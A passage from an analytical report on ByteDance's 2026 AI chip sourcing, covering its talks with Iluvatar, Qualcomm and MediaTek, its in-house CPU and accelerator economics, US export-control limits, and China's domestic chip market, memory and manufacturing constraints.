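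A month later, Reuters's own sources said Qualcomm was still discussing design services with ByteDance, that the talks might not lead to any chips, and that ByteDance might consider other partners. InfoQuest's *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (2026), a Thai summary of the Reuters story, says the chips could include video processors, with commercial production planned by the end of the year. The two companies may have agreed on the sale of Qualcomm's own ASICs by then, but apparently not on the design work.

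By October, ByteDance was also in advanced talks with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. The two companies had yet to decide the quantity, according to 杨 (2026) in *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心*, which cites Bloomberg. ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest ASIC customer, after Google's parent, Alphabet. Bloomberg said ByteDance was in talks with MediaTek because it could not buy the best Nvidia chips, and Huawei and other Chinese makers could not meet all its needs.

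### The server CPU

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's operating system and most of its software. A server CPU has dozens or hundreds of cores, and each can run its own program, with each step depending on the result of the last. An accelerator has thousands of simpler units that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This makes it far faster than a CPU at running a language model, but it can't run an operating system or a web browser, so an AI server needs both.

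ByteDance aims to finish its next CPU design by early 2027 and mass-produce the chip in the second half of that year. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post exclusive of 29 June, attributes this to three people familiar with the matter. One of them said ByteDance had used an early version internally since late 2025. Qualcomm is helping to speed up the work and secure manufacturing capacity.

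That timetable looks optimistic. 鲍 cites industry analysts who say mass production usually starts 18 to 24 months after a final design, which would put it in the second half of 2028 or later. ByteDance was also still choosing an instruction set, the basic commands a processor understands. The options were Arm's, which chip designers license, and RISC-V, which is free to use. Designers normally settle this early because so much of the chip and its software depends on it.

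ByteDance's CPU and accelerator are easy to confuse because both are in-house chips and Qualcomm's name comes up with both. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, has an alternative headline about "an AI accelerator to rival Nvidia within months". But the article appeared eight days after the South China Morning Post's exclusive, and its summary mentions Qualcomm's help in securing manufacturing capacity. Both details suggest that the chip it describes is the CPU, which would replace chips from Intel and AMD, not Nvidia's accelerators.

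AI agents increase the demand for CPUs because much of their work happens outside the model. When a coding agent writes a program, the model generates the code on an accelerator, but a CPU compiles it, runs the tests and sends back the results. Web searches, database queries and the scheduling of each step also run on CPUs. A chatbot that only answers questions needs much less CPU work.

Agents may also need isolated virtual computers to work in, which stay reserved while the model is thinking. Suppose that a million agents run at once and each has four CPU cores:

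1,000,000 agents × 4 cores ÷ 128 cores per CPU ≈ 31,000 CPUs

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why CPU prices would matter to a company with many agents. According to 鲍, Intel and AMD had raised their CPU prices by 10% to 35% in a few months. An in-house CPU could reduce that cost and leave more money for accelerators, but it would not replace the chips that ByteDance discussed buying from Iluvatar.

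### When an in-house chip pays for itself

A company that designs its own advanced chip spends a great deal before the first one is made. It pays engineers for years, licenses ready-made parts of the design, and buys prototypes and the masks used to print the circuits. After that, it pays only for each chip's manufacturing, memory, packaging and testing. A company that buys chips from a supplier pays for these too, plus a share of the supplier's design costs and the supplier's profit.

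ByteDance has not published its design costs, so the following example rests on assumptions. Suppose that 500 engineers work for three years at 1.5 million yuan a year each, which comes to 2.25 billion yuan, and that everything else costs 1.25 billion. Each finished chip then costs 25,000 yuan to make and replaces one that would have cost 50,000, roughly the estimated price of a Cambricon chip:

3.5 billion yuan ÷ (50,000 − 25,000) = 140,000 chips

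The reported plan for 2026 would not have reached that point, but the later target of 350,000 chips would have easily passed it. The result also depends heavily on performance. If an in-house chip does only three-quarters of the work of a purchased one, it replaces 37,500 yuan of purchases, and the saving per chip falls by half.

| Work done compared with the bought chip | Saving per chip, yuan | Chips needed to break even | Net result at 100,000 chips, billion yuan | Net result at 350,000 chips, billion yuan |
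| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125% | 37,500 | 93,000 | +0.3 | +9.6 |
| 100% | 25,000 | 140,000 | −1.0 | +5.3 |
| 75% | 12,500 | 280,000 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | Never | −3.5 | −3.5 |

LatePost's report of weak performance matters because a chip that falls far enough short may never be worth making in volume, even though ByteDance has already paid for the design. The successor also adds to the fixed cost. If it cost another 1.75 billion yuan and matched the bought chip, ByteDance would need 210,000 chips to recover the cost of both designs.

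A custom chip can exceed 100% because it can leave out whatever its owner doesn't need. ByteDance knows which number formats its Doubao models use, how large their experts are and how much cache a typical request needs, so it could balance arithmetic, memory and links between chips to suit. But it has to settle that balance long before the chip enters service, so a design that closely fits one generation of Doubao could be a poor fit for the next.

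The same calculation is much less favourable for a cheap chip like the Zhikai. Iluvatar's 35.6% margin on a 12,000-yuan chip is only about 4,300 yuan. If ByteDance could make an equivalent chip at Iluvatar's cost, it would have to make about 820,000 to recover the fixed cost of 3.5 billion yuan. A simpler chip would cost less to design, but even at half the fixed cost ByteDance would need about 410,000. So it makes more sense for ByteDance to design a replacement for expensive accelerators and buy the cheap ones.

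An in-house chip could be worth making even if it saved ByteDance no money, because in 2026 the company could not get as many accelerators as it wanted. The case would be stronger if a foreign foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) produced the chip, because it would not compete with Huawei's and Cambricon's chips for scarce production capacity in China.

### How US rules limit chips made abroad

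US export controls cover many of the chips that Samsung and TSMC make for Chinese customers. The US claims this authority because the factories use American technology. A chip that ByteDance designs in China and has made in South Korea or Taiwan can therefore need an American licence before it is shipped to China.

The foundry does not need a licence if the chip stays below the performance limits. Bloomberg reported that the Qualcomm deal appeared to comply with the controls, and that TSMC would not be at legal risk as long as the chips stayed below them, according to Quartz (2026). One limit is the total processing performance of 4,800 described earlier. For 8-bit arithmetic, that allows just under:

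4,800 ÷ 8 = 600 trillion operations per second

This is about twice the speed of Nvidia's H20. A chip at that speed would take at least 0.23 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt with the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier. The separate limit on performance relative to chip area would also keep ByteDance from taking full advantage of the most advanced manufacturing processes.

Because neither limit covers memory bandwidth, ByteDance could have a chip made abroad with modest computing power and very fast memory, which would suit decode well. The US government could still restrict such chips, as it did Nvidia's H20 in April 2025.

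A foundry must also confirm that a customer's chip is below the limits. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security told foundries to presume that chips made on processes of about 16 nanometres or finer were restricted AI chips. A foundry can set the presumption aside if the designer is on an approved list, or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Companies with headquarters in China can't join the list, so ByteDance would normally have to rely on the transistor count. Large server CPUs can have more than 30 billion transistors, so the presumption could affect the CPU project too.

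Qualcomm and MediaTek were both on the original list, which could make them useful partners for ByteDance, at least for chips they design themselves. But 鲍 writes that ByteDance worked with Qualcomm on the CPU because it hoped to benefit from Qualcomm's influence with TSMC, where Qualcomm is a much larger customer.

### Stopgap or second source?

Iluvatar's 50,000 chips are few compared with ByteDance's plans for its own chips, and very few compared with the reported Qualcomm deal. The table counts all chips equally, although a Zhikai chip probably does much less work than one designed to compete with Nvidia's.

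| Source of chips | Reported volume | Compared with 50,000 | Last reported status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iluvatar | At least 50,000 in 2026 | – | In talks, or already bought |
| ByteDance's accelerator | At least 100,000 in 2026 | 2 times | Weak performance, successor in development |
| ByteDance's accelerator, later target | Up to 350,000 | 7 times | No date given |
| Qualcomm ASICs | Millions | At least 40 times | Deal reported by Bloomberg |
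| MediaTek ASICs | Undecided | – | Advanced talks in October |

The order looks more like a stopgap than a lasting second source. ByteDance expected samples of its own accelerator by the end of March, so it could have known about the weak performance before the Iluvatar talks became public in June. In that case, 50,000 Iluvatar chips would have replaced up to half of the 100,000 accelerators it had planned, but probably much less of their computing power. No source has linked the weak performance to the talks, and ByteDance was so short of chips that it might have wanted Iluvatar's anyway.

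The December report on ByteDance's 2027 spending does not mention Iluvatar, which also suggests a temporary role. ByteDance will need a small outside supplier much less if the accelerator's successor works or if the Qualcomm chips arrive in the reported numbers.

ByteDance is nevertheless preparing to use Chinese chips for the long term. In early December its Seed division, which develops its AI models, said it had completed the initial training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. It plans larger training runs on the next generation of chips, according to 第一财经. The article does not name the chipmaker. The training experience would help Iluvatar only if ByteDance gained it on Tiangai chips or wrote software that also works on them.

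Iluvatar's best chance of becoming a lasting supplier is in low-cost inference, where ByteDance would save little by designing its own chip. But other small Chinese chipmakers could compete for the same work, and ByteDance was already talking to some of them in June. If ByteDance placed a second large order after its own accelerator was available in volume, that would be good evidence that Iluvatar had become a lasting supplier.

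## How far Chinese chips can replace foreign ones

Chinese companies supplied about 41% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to IDC, and very probably more than half in the first half of 2026. IDC counts every card equally, regardless of its computing power or price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much total computing power in 2026 as Nvidia does worldwide.

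### Market shares

The market shares come from two IDC reports that Reuters saw. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) gives the 2025 figures, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for early 2026. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) gives the half-year total of 2.008 million accelerators. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from rounded percentages.

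| Maker | Cards in 2025 | Share | Cards in first half of 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 82,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |
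| AMD and smaller Chinese makers | about 420,000 | 10% | about 380,000 | 19% |

The five Chinese makers named for 2026 have a combined share of 47%. For the Chinese total to stay below half, AMD would have had to ship more than 320,000 cards in six months, twice as many as in all of 2025. Li (2026) had already put the Chinese share above half in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

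Chinese makers more than made up for Nvidia's decline in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer cards than a year earlier, while all other makers together shipped about 640,000 more. But much of Huawei's growth came in late 2025. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 cards in the first half of 2025, and therefore at most about 510,000 in the second half. The 572,000 it shipped in the first half of 2026 was probably only 10% to 20% more than in the previous six months.

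Nvidia's 678,000 cards are hard to reconcile with Huang's remark that its share had fallen to zero. They also rule out the research firm Bernstein's forecast, reported in TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), that Nvidia would have 8% of the market in 2026. IDC expects full-year shipments to grow 19%, to about 4.8 million. Eight per cent of that is about 380,000, which Nvidia had passed by June. TrendForce came closer, forecasting that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the high-end market, according to Tom's Hardware.

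IDC did not break down Nvidia's total by product or say whether it included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few of the cards can have been H200s, because in July a US official described H200 exports as "minimal". The rest could have been older H20s, workstation cards, or chips that entered China without a licence.

### Why counting cards misleads

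Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) points out that IDC's figures don't measure computing capacity or revenue. IDC counts a Zhikai chip that sells for about $1,775 the same as an Nvidia B300 at roughly $40,000. ByteDance's 50,000 Iluvatar chips would be about 1% of the cards IDC expects for 2026. Their estimated price of $89 million would be less than 0.2% of the $50 billion that Huang says the Chinese market is worth.

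The Chinese total is much lower when only high-end accelerators are counted. DIGITIMES (2026) expected Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million of them in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards in 2025. If the two firms otherwise count in the same way, nearly half of IDC's Chinese cards were not high-end.

IDC also counts GPUs separately from other accelerators. GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000 in the first half of 2026, while shipments of other accelerators grew almost 80% to 1.016 million. This split does not isolate the cheap inference chips, because the other accelerators include Huawei's Ascend chips, some of which are for training. Iluvatar's Zhikai chips are GPGPUs, so they presumably count as GPUs.

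Cheap chips inflate the Chinese share, but the Nvidia chips sold in China may be weak too. The next table compares Huawei's and Nvidia's first-half shipments in H100 equivalents. Huawei's figure is based on the average performance of the chips Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. For Nvidia, the table shows three extreme cases.

| Shipments | Arithmetic, in H100s | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
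| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, 572,000 chips | 340,000 | 440,000 |
| Nvidia, 678,000 chips, all H20 | 100,000 | 810,000 |
| Nvidia, 678,000 chips, all H200 | 680,000 | 970,000 |
| Nvidia, 678,000 chips, all B200 | 1,530,000 | 1,620,000 |

If Nvidia sold only H20s, Huawei supplied more than three times as much computing power as Nvidia, so the card count understates the Chinese position. The count overstates it if a large share of Nvidia's cards were B200s. In all three cases, Nvidia supplied more memory bandwidth, which matters most for generating tokens.

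Worldwide, Nvidia's lead is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, with a wider gap in computing power.

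### How Beijing steers buyers

Beijing's strictest known rule covers data centres built with public money. In November 2025 two people told Reuters that new projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. They would decide case by case on projects further along (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

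The government has not published the order. Tom's Hardware called it a formal shift from earlier policies that only discouraged foreign chips. Local governments were already building computing centres in 2025, many with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", according to Khaleej Times.

This rule does not cover private companies that build without state funds, so import approvals and informal guidance matter more to ByteDance. Subsidies also make Chinese chips more attractive. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some data centres with Chinese chips, after ByteDance and other companies had complained that such chips used more power.

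*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres that would use 80% Chinese technology. The $295 billion total averages $59 billion a year, less than the $70 billion that ByteDance alone considered spending in 2026.

China has also let chipmakers list before they make a profit. The Shanghai exchange's listing committee approved Moore Threads 88 days after accepting its application, and the shares began trading in December 2025. The company lost 1.02 billion yuan that year. MetaX, which lost 781 million yuan, also listed in Shanghai. Listings help these companies pay for parts long before customers pay them, as Iluvatar's July share sale showed.

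### Factories and yields

Policy can guarantee demand, but Chinese factories still have to make the chips. SMIC, the main manufacturer, makes them on silicon discs called wafers. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. SemiAnalysis therefore expected SMIC to no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend production by the end of 2025.

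That forecast concerns the number of chips, but SMIC's chips are still less capable. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade.

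Yield, the share of chips that work, falls quickly as chips get larger, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which a smartphone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate:

yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of silicon, each about 665 square millimetres. At that size the formula gives a yield of 18%, close to the 20% reported for Cambricon's chips. For the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced each piece to about 400 square millimetres, which raises the yield to 35%. More of the smaller pieces also fit on a wafer, so each wafer gives about 3.3 times as many good ones. The 70% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why Huawei would accept a smaller chip once it could no longer rely on silicon from TSMC.

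### High-bandwidth memory

In 2026, memory limits Chinese AI chip production more than the supply of processor dies does. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US export controls cut off the supply at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of those stacks in 2026 and estimates that its production that year will depend on four sources of memory.

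| Chip | Estimated production in 2026 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM, and about a third would need foreign HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but even without smuggled memory, the stockpile would be enough for 280,000 of the 910Cs.

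The shortage is worse for smaller companies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the HBM from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and all of it from XMC, which makes a tenth as much. If those supplies are enough for 240,000 of Huawei's chips with 96 GB each, the rest of CXMT's output would be enough for:

240,000 ÷ (75% + 10%) × 25% ≈ 71,000 chips

Cambricon alone aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026. It and its smaller rivals must therefore rely on foreign HBM, give each chip less memory or use a slower kind. Iluvatar doesn't say what memory the Zhikai uses. If the chip doesn't use HBM, it would avoid the HBM shortage, which would help explain how Iluvatar could offer tens of thousands of Zhikai chips.

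Supply should grow quickly from this low level. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Those wafers take about five months to become finished AI chips, so much of the 2026 expansion will not increase shipments until 2027.

### Packaging

TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists chipmaking and advanced packaging with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as areas where China's access remains severely constrained. For packaging, it refers to CoWoS, the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's chips.

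China is stronger in packaging than in the other two areas. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience, and US export controls don't cover many of the machines used. Besi, a leading maker of tools for bonding chips together, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work. Each failed package can waste scarce memory, but the memory supply limits output far more than these failures do.

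### Software

After ByteDance buys a chip, its engineers have to make it run fast. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's CANN software is years behind CUDA, the Nvidia software it is meant to replace. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish.

Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips than training is, but its speed still depends heavily on software. In a SemiAnalysis test on an Nvidia system, each GPU produced 1,920 tokens a second with one set of inference software and 9,228 with another. Poorly tuned software could slow a Chinese chip far more than its hardware limits do.

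Huawei has published much of CANN's code and connected it to widely used tools such as PyTorch. Its Ascend 950 also has hardware support for CUDA's style of programming. Chinese developers now have a strong reason to help fix CANN because they can't get enough Nvidia chips. Other chipmakers are adapting popular models to run on their chips. Cambricon supports DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, among others, according to *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper Global Times.

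Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. It planned a system of 8,192 Ascend chips for the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72 GPUs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems. But data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links, so the software must keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. This can work well for mixture-of-experts models, whose messages are small.

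For now, replacement has gone furthest in inference. Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese chips fall short for training but offer real competition in inference, and Li found that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. ByteDance trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, which shows that training on them is possible, but the company has not published how long it took or what it cost.

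### Did Chinese chips become plentiful?

In May 2026 James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said that Chinese AI chips would become available in large quantities in the second half of the year, according to The Standard. Full shipment figures will not come out until 2027, but forecasts suggest that supply rose. IDC's full-year figure implies shipments of about 2.75 million cards of all makes in the second half, 37% more than in the first. To reach Epoch AI's full-year estimate of 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 cards in the second half, 62% more than in the first.

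The shortage continued despite the larger supply. Baidu warned in August that chips could remain scarce. Qianer Liu reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the government might let some companies buy a new Nvidia workstation chip because they were struggling to find enough computing power. In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million such cards, 1.5 times the number of accelerators shipped in China in the first half of the year.

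Some of the most useful Chinese chips also came late. The first cluster of Huawei's 950DT chips began operating in mid-November, and Baidu expected its M100 to be ready for mass production only by the end of the year.

Mitchell was probably right that many more Chinese chips would become available, but demand grew faster than supply. By December, Tencent and Alibaba, like ByteDance, were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne. The shift is weak evidence that Chinese chips had become plentiful, because the companies were responding to new US restrictions.

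### The other second-tier chipmakers

The analysts Liu cited in the South China Morning Post counted Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame as Iluvatar's peers. The table compares their results with those of Iluvatar and Cambricon, using figures from Global Times, Lee and Iluvatar's accounts. The last column gives average quarterly revenue for the first half of 2026, except for MetaX, whose figure covers only the first quarter.

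| Company | 2025 revenue growth | 2025 net profit or loss, million yuan | 2026 revenue per quarter, million yuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambricon | 453% | +2,060 | 2,998 |
| Moore Threads | 243% | −1,020 | 868 |
| MetaX | 121% | −781 | 562 |
| Iluvatar | 92% | −1,004 | 473 |
| Biren | 207% | – | – |
| Enflame | – | – | – |

Moore Threads looks the strongest of the smaller companies. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025, and its net loss shrank by 96%. Its gross margin fell from about 69% to 57%, but that is still far above the 17% that Iluvatar reported.

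Enflame's first-quarter revenue rose almost sixteenfold, mostly because the same quarter of 2025 had been very weak. The company expected revenue for the first half to grow by 259% to 289%, reaching about the total for all of 2025.

Global Times names several cities that use Moore Threads chips, but no large customers. Tencent has been Enflame's main customer and is also a large shareholder. That could make Enflame an awkward supplier for ByteDance, much as Baidu's control makes Kunlunxin one. No public report names ByteDance as a customer of any of the four.

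Few of the smaller Chinese chipmakers had shown that they could fill an order as large as Iluvatar's. MetaX made about 66,000 cards, or 4% of the Chinese cards in IDC's 2025 count. All the Chinese companies other than MetaX, Iluvatar and the larger makers accounted for only about 143,000 between them. If Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame had roughly equal shares of that total, each shipped fewer than 50,000 cards that year.

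### What export controls achieved

Some critics of US export controls argue that keeping Nvidia out gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to grow. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would profit from looser rules, has repeatedly said that the controls force American companies to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, doubts the value of the controls for a different reason. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, he argues that denying China individual chips has less strategic value than it once did, and that data centres, electricity and speed of deployment now matter more.

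Supporters of the export controls look at total computing power. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire accepted that a country can combine many weaker chips, but said the measure that matters is quality multiplied by quantity. David Feith told Congress in June 2026 that China's best chips were falling further behind, "thanks in significant part" to the controls.

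Sales figures support the first argument. Chinese chipmakers have gained market share and customers, Cambricon has become profitable, and unprofitable companies have raised large sums from investors. A captive market also gives chipmakers bug reports and engineering help from the country's best AI developers, which subsidies can't easily buy.

But in 2026 much of the protection from foreign competition came from Beijing. Washington had approved the export of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but China let in few of them before the autumn. If each was about as powerful as an H100, they would have matched Huawei's entire output for the year, which Epoch AI estimated at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. China gave up this computing power while its AI companies were short of chips. Looser American rules alone would therefore not have won back the market for Nvidia, though Beijing might have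 been less determined to replace foreign chips if the United States had never restricted them.

The evidence for the second argument is stronger. Accelerator shipments in China, counting all makers, grew by only about 5% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while Doubao's token use rose elevenfold in about a year. Chinese companies met some of their demand abroad and with more efficient models, but they were still short of chips, and Chinese makers could sell nearly everything they made.

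The two arguments are partly about different controls. Controls on finished Nvidia chips help Chinese chipmakers find customers, while controls on HBM and chipmaking machines limit how much they can make. The HBM controls probably held back Chinese production the most in 2026, because SMIC appeared to have enough capacity for Huawei and packaging was easier to expand.

Huawei's memory shortage could ease as the Chinese company CXMT makes more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Nvidia would therefore still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028, down from nearly 200 times in 2026. By then, the restrictions on lithography machines would matter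 more than those on memory.
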